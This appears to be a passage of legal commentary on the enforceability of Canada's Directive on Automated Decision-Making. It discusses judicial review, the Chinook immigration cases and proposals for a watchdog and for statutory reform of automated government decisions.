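| Most severe | Frozen funds, "receivership" | Dismissal |

The Directive does provide for sanctions, contrary to Daly's claim, although it doesn't attach a particular penalty to any breach. Section 12 of the *Financial Administration Act* backs these sanctions by letting a deputy head (the civil servant who runs a department) set penalties up to dismissal, but a deputy head can discipline someone only for cause.

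The weakness of these powers is that the framework makes the deputy head responsible for the first response to a breach. The deputy head must consider the harm done and whether the breach was deliberate. Under the Directive, the deputy head also approves Level III systems, and so might have to respond to a breach in a system he or she had approved. The Treasury Board can step in if the breach is significant, for instance by requiring an audit or referring the matter to the Auditor General.

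Compliance appears patchy. In *Fair Process* (2025), a master's thesis on automation in Canadian immigration, Wei William Tao counted 26 published impact assessments as of June 2025. No department had rated its system as high or very high impact, although one system was an app that uses facial recognition to monitor people facing removal from Canada. Tao also found that very few of the assessments had publicly available peer reviews. Some of those gaps may be lawful, since Level I systems don't need a review.

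The Directive binds officials in the way that an employer's rules bind staff, but the public can't enforce it. Someone refused by an automated system can report a breach of the Directive, but the compliance framework gives her no right to an investigation or a remedy. Tao calls the Directive both "mandatory" and "non-binding", and both words are right if the first describes officials' duty to their employer and the second describes the government's obligations to the public.

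The Treasury Board issued the Directive as policy, but it could perhaps have chosen a stronger instrument, a regulation. Section 7 of the *Financial Administration Act* (1985) lets the Board act on general administrative policy, and section 10 separately lets it make regulations, including on administrative standards of performance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's November 2024 draft left the clause on the Directive's legal authority unchanged, so the 2025 revision probably did not alter the Directive's status.

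### Daly's reply to those who prefer legislation

Daly argues that binding law can also require very little, so he doesn't conclude that Parliament should simply turn the Directive into a statute. His main example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people a right against solely automated decisions, but the right doesn't apply if the person consents or a law creates an exception. Such a law must provide "suitable measures" to protect the person, but many kinds of safeguard could qualify. Daly also reads the Regulation as giving people a right to high-level information about the system, but no free-standing right to an explanation of a particular decision.

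This reading is now somewhat dated. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) surveys rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on automated decisions. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

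Daly's comparison also leaves out enforcement. A person in the EU can take a breach of the Regulation to a data protection authority or a court, and can claim compensation. The Directive requires more than Article 22 in some respects, such as peer review, but a person in Canada could not sue over a missing review. So the comparison shows that legislation can be weak in content, but not that making the Directive's duties binding would achieve little.

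His other objection is that legislation is static. A statutory code written for one generation of technology may require steps that later become pointless, and officials would still have to follow them. This is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out a right to an explanation, which does not depend on how the software works.

### Four routes to court

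Daly's post doesn't work through the ways in which a litigant might rely on the Directive. General Canadian doctrine suggests four.

A court can order officials to perform a public legal duty that they owe to the applicant, but an internal policy does not normally create such a duty. In *Martineau v Matsqui Institution* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a prison commissioner's directives were administrative rather than legislative, even though a statute authorised them. A court would probably hold that the Directive is administrative too.

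Tao cites one exception, *Nookala* (2016), in which the Federal Court treated the immigration department's instructions on post-graduation work permits as more than guidelines. Those instructions set out who could get a permit, whereas most of the Directive covers how managers are to run a system.

Tao also reports that Daly's framework for analysing soft law considers whether the language is imperative, how detailed and precise it is, and how it is intended to affect third parties. By these criteria, a court would have more reason to give legal effect to the Directive's rule that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV than to its duty to develop monitoring processes. Both are imperative, but the first is precise and directly affects the applicant, while the second lets the department decide what the processes are.

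Under the doctrine of legitimate expectations, a court can hold a public body to a clear and unambiguous promise to follow a procedure, but it cannot use the doctrine to order a particular result. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that published immigration guidelines had created such an expectation, but found that the minister had met it.

Suppose a department publishes an assessment that rates its system at Level III, then lets the software refuse an applicant without involving an official. She could argue that the assessment and the Directive together amounted to a promise of a human decision-maker. If she won, a person would make a new decision, which could also be a refusal.

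The argument depends on the department's rating of the system. If it had rated the system at Level II, the Directive would not have promised her a human decision-maker, and she would have had to challenge the rating itself. By Tao's count, no system with a published assessment had been rated high enough for her to make this argument. A claim based on the duty to explain refusals may be more promising, since that duty applies from a lower level. Tao doubts that the Directive can support such claims because it is not binding, but he may be too pessimistic, since the guidelines in *Agraira* weren't binding either.

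Under *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on how courts review administrative decisions, a reasonable decision must be justified in light of the facts and law that bear on it. Policies can help a court judge whether a decision meets that standard. Tao gives the example of the refugee board's guideline on sexual orientation and gender identity. The guideline has contributed to rulings that overturned decisions because board members had not considered the issues it raises.

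The Directive is harder to use than the refugee guideline when judging whether a decision is reasonable. The guideline sets out what a board member should consider when deciding a claim, whereas the Directive mostly governs what the department does before it launches a system. An officer's reasons for refusing a visa could therefore be reasonable even if nobody had peer-reviewed the software.

Procedural fairness is an applicant's most secure ground for challenging a decision because courts impose the duty of fairness independently of the Directive. They require more procedural protection when a decision has serious consequences. A breach of the Directive might still help the applicant as evidence of the procedure the government considered appropriate.

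No court appears to have applied the Directive against a department by any of these routes. Two July 2026 surveys of the immigration cases, *AI and accountability* (Karas 2026) and *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi 2026), mention no such ruling.

### Where judicial review works and where it stops

Daly's example of successful judicial review is *Barre* (2022). Two women had obtained refugee status as Somalis, and the government sought to take it away. It relied on photo comparisons to argue that they were Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits under other names. The women objected that the comparisons probably came from facial recognition software, which is notoriously unreliable for Black women. The decision-maker rejected the objection and vacated their status. Justice Go quashed that decision, mainly because the decision-maker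 gave inadequate reasons for refusing to look into the suspected use of the software.

The women in *Barre* faced a formal decision against them and knew which evidence to attack, and the weakness of facial recognition was already well known. Daly's three limits on judicial review concern people who lack such advantages.

Courts enforce administrative law, not the wider standard of administrative justice, and usually only where a decision affects someone's rights or interests. A regulator that uses software to choose whom to investigate has no enforceable duty to those people when it opens a file. A court might intervene if the software targeted a particular group, but Daly notes that the evidence to prove this is usually unavailable. He also argues that courts have nothing to review where technology only approves people. That is true of the approvals, but an officer may refuse applicants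 the system did not approve, and they can challenge those refusals.

Immigration applicants also need the court's permission to proceed, and they must apply for it within 15 days if the decision arose in Canada or 60 days if it arose abroad. According to Tao, most cases end without a judgment, because the court denies permission without giving reasons or the parties discontinue. The government can also offer to reopen a file. Most applicants accept, which helps them but prevents a ruling on the technology.

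The second limit is that a court normally considers only the record, meaning the information that was before the decision-maker. If triage has made an officer more suspicious of the files that reach her, nothing in the record will show it. Tao cites Daly's separate observation that Canadian governments have no general "duty of candour" in judicial review, meaning a duty to disclose relevant material without being asked.

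The third issue is remedies. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust students' grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Daly argues that a student who sued would at best have won a declaration that the regulator had acted unlawfully. If a court had quashed her grade, she would have had no grade at all, and it was very unlikely to order a university to admit her.

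Canadian immigration applicants can get a more useful remedy, because the court can quash a refusal and send the application back. But Tao reports that officers increasingly refuse the same people again, sometimes with the same standard wording. Quashing one refusal also does not require the department to change its software.

### The Chinook cases

Most of the Canadian litigation concerns Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from immigration files and helps officers draft reasons. The immigration department says Chinook uses no AI to decide applications and makes no recommendations. These cases therefore offer limited guidance on how a court would treat software that sorts or approves applications itself.

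In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been denied a work permit argued that the officer had used AI to help reach the decision. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision and held that the use of AI did not determine whether the decision was reasonable. Pushor Mitchell's *Are Decision-Makers Being Replaced with AI?* (2024) cites similar findings in *Khorasgani* (2023) and *Kumar* (2024).

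Applicants have done better when they challenged the officer's reasons. As Karas and Asadi explain, Justice Grammond accepted in *Safarian* (2023) that officers may use boilerplate, but set aside the refusal because its reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), he found that the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. He warned that a tool that gives officers a truncated view of an application may lead to unreasonable decisions, but did not find that Chinook had caused the error in this case.

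*Mehrara* (2024) is the fullest test so far of how much the government must disclose. An Iranian woman applied to study in Canada, accompanied by her child. The officer doubted that her studies made sense for someone already running a business, and according to the reasons, the department had processed the file with "Chinook 3+". The applicants asked for the officer's working notes, the spreadsheet behind them and any "risk indicators" (warnings that can appear in Chinook). Tao gave expert evidence for the applicants, so his account of the case is a participant's.

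Justice Battista set aside the refusal because the officer had not dealt with the woman's detailed evidence about her career. But he held that the government did not have to produce the Chinook material:

- The working notes recorded the officer's thoughts, which were marginally relevant at most to whether her reasons held up.
- The spreadsheet only organised information that the department also kept elsewhere.
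- The risk indicators had played no part. The file showed none, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were.

He warned that the department's daily deletion of Chinook material might not be best practice, and that a future case could require more disclosure, especially if it involved risk indicators.

Daly discusses the ruling in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on Administrative Law Matters. He summarises the applicant's right to know about the technology as "not much at all". As he reads the judgment, the government need not disclose more unless the reasons themselves suggest that technology was used in a way that could make the decision unreasonable or unfair. He knew of no Canadian case that had met this condition. He concludes that critics should focus on access-to-information requests and statutory reform.

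The condition is hard to meet because officers write the reasons, and an applicant may need the undisclosed material to show what the officers left out. The Directive could help without being enforceable. If a department followed the 2024 draft and told refused applicants how officers had used a system's output, those applicants would have the kind of evidence that was missing in *Mehrara*.

Later rulings have not made the task easier. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes two. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), the applicant argued that near-identical refusals for her whole family showed that software had decided them. The court said the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. The court added that using Chinook does not raise an issue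 of fairness or reasonableness without "clear evidence".

Under that phrase, applicants may have to prove little more than a link between the tool and the error, which earlier cases already required. But they may have to pay for an expert to do so, and the applicants in *Mehrara* had one and still failed on this point. As of July 2026, Karas still treats *Haghshenas* as the leading authority and cites no ruling from that year on the government's use of automation. The most consequential recent case in his account, *Hussein* (2025), is about a lawyer who submitted authorities invented by an AI research tool.

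### A watchdog and a stronger statute

Access-to-information requests, the first of Daly's alternatives, can reveal how a system works before anyone sues. In his project description on Administrative Law Matters, he proposed finding a public clue that an agency was mining data, then making a narrow request about it. But Tao, who has made many such requests, finds that the answers come late and heavily redacted. An applicant who has 15 days to go to court can't rely on them.

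In the final section of his longer article, Daly proposes a specialised watchdog to address the limits he finds in judicial review. A watchdog could examine approvals as well as refusals, and the system itself instead of one applicant's file. It could also recommend a change to the software that would help everyone affected.

The project description calls for "appropriately equipped" watchdogs, which would need people who understand the technology. It also notes a risk that other scholars have raised, that auditing would give power to experts who are not themselves accountable. A watchdog that could only make recommendations would depend on departments' goodwill, much as the Directive does now. It would need powers from Parliament to compel departments to hand over records or suspend a system.

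Tao concentrates on the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which authorises automated decisions in broad terms. The government has made no regulations on how officials should use that power. Tao proposes adding procedural protections to the Act, together with a procedural code, so that officials get decisions "right the first time" and fewer people need to go to court. The Canadian Bar Association made a similar proposal in May 2025. It wants the Act to set binding principles, such as notice, human review and regular audits, and regulations to supply the details, including mandatory impact assessments and enforceable redress.

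This division partly addresses Daly's worry about static law, because the government can amend regulations without a new Act of Parliament. It would also place legal duties on the department that applicants could rely on in court, which the Directive does not. Applicants would still have to find out that the department had breached a duty, so the disclosure rules would matter as much as the duties. Because Tao's amendments would apply only to immigration, someone refused employment insurance by an automated system would still have to rely on the Directive and general administrative law.
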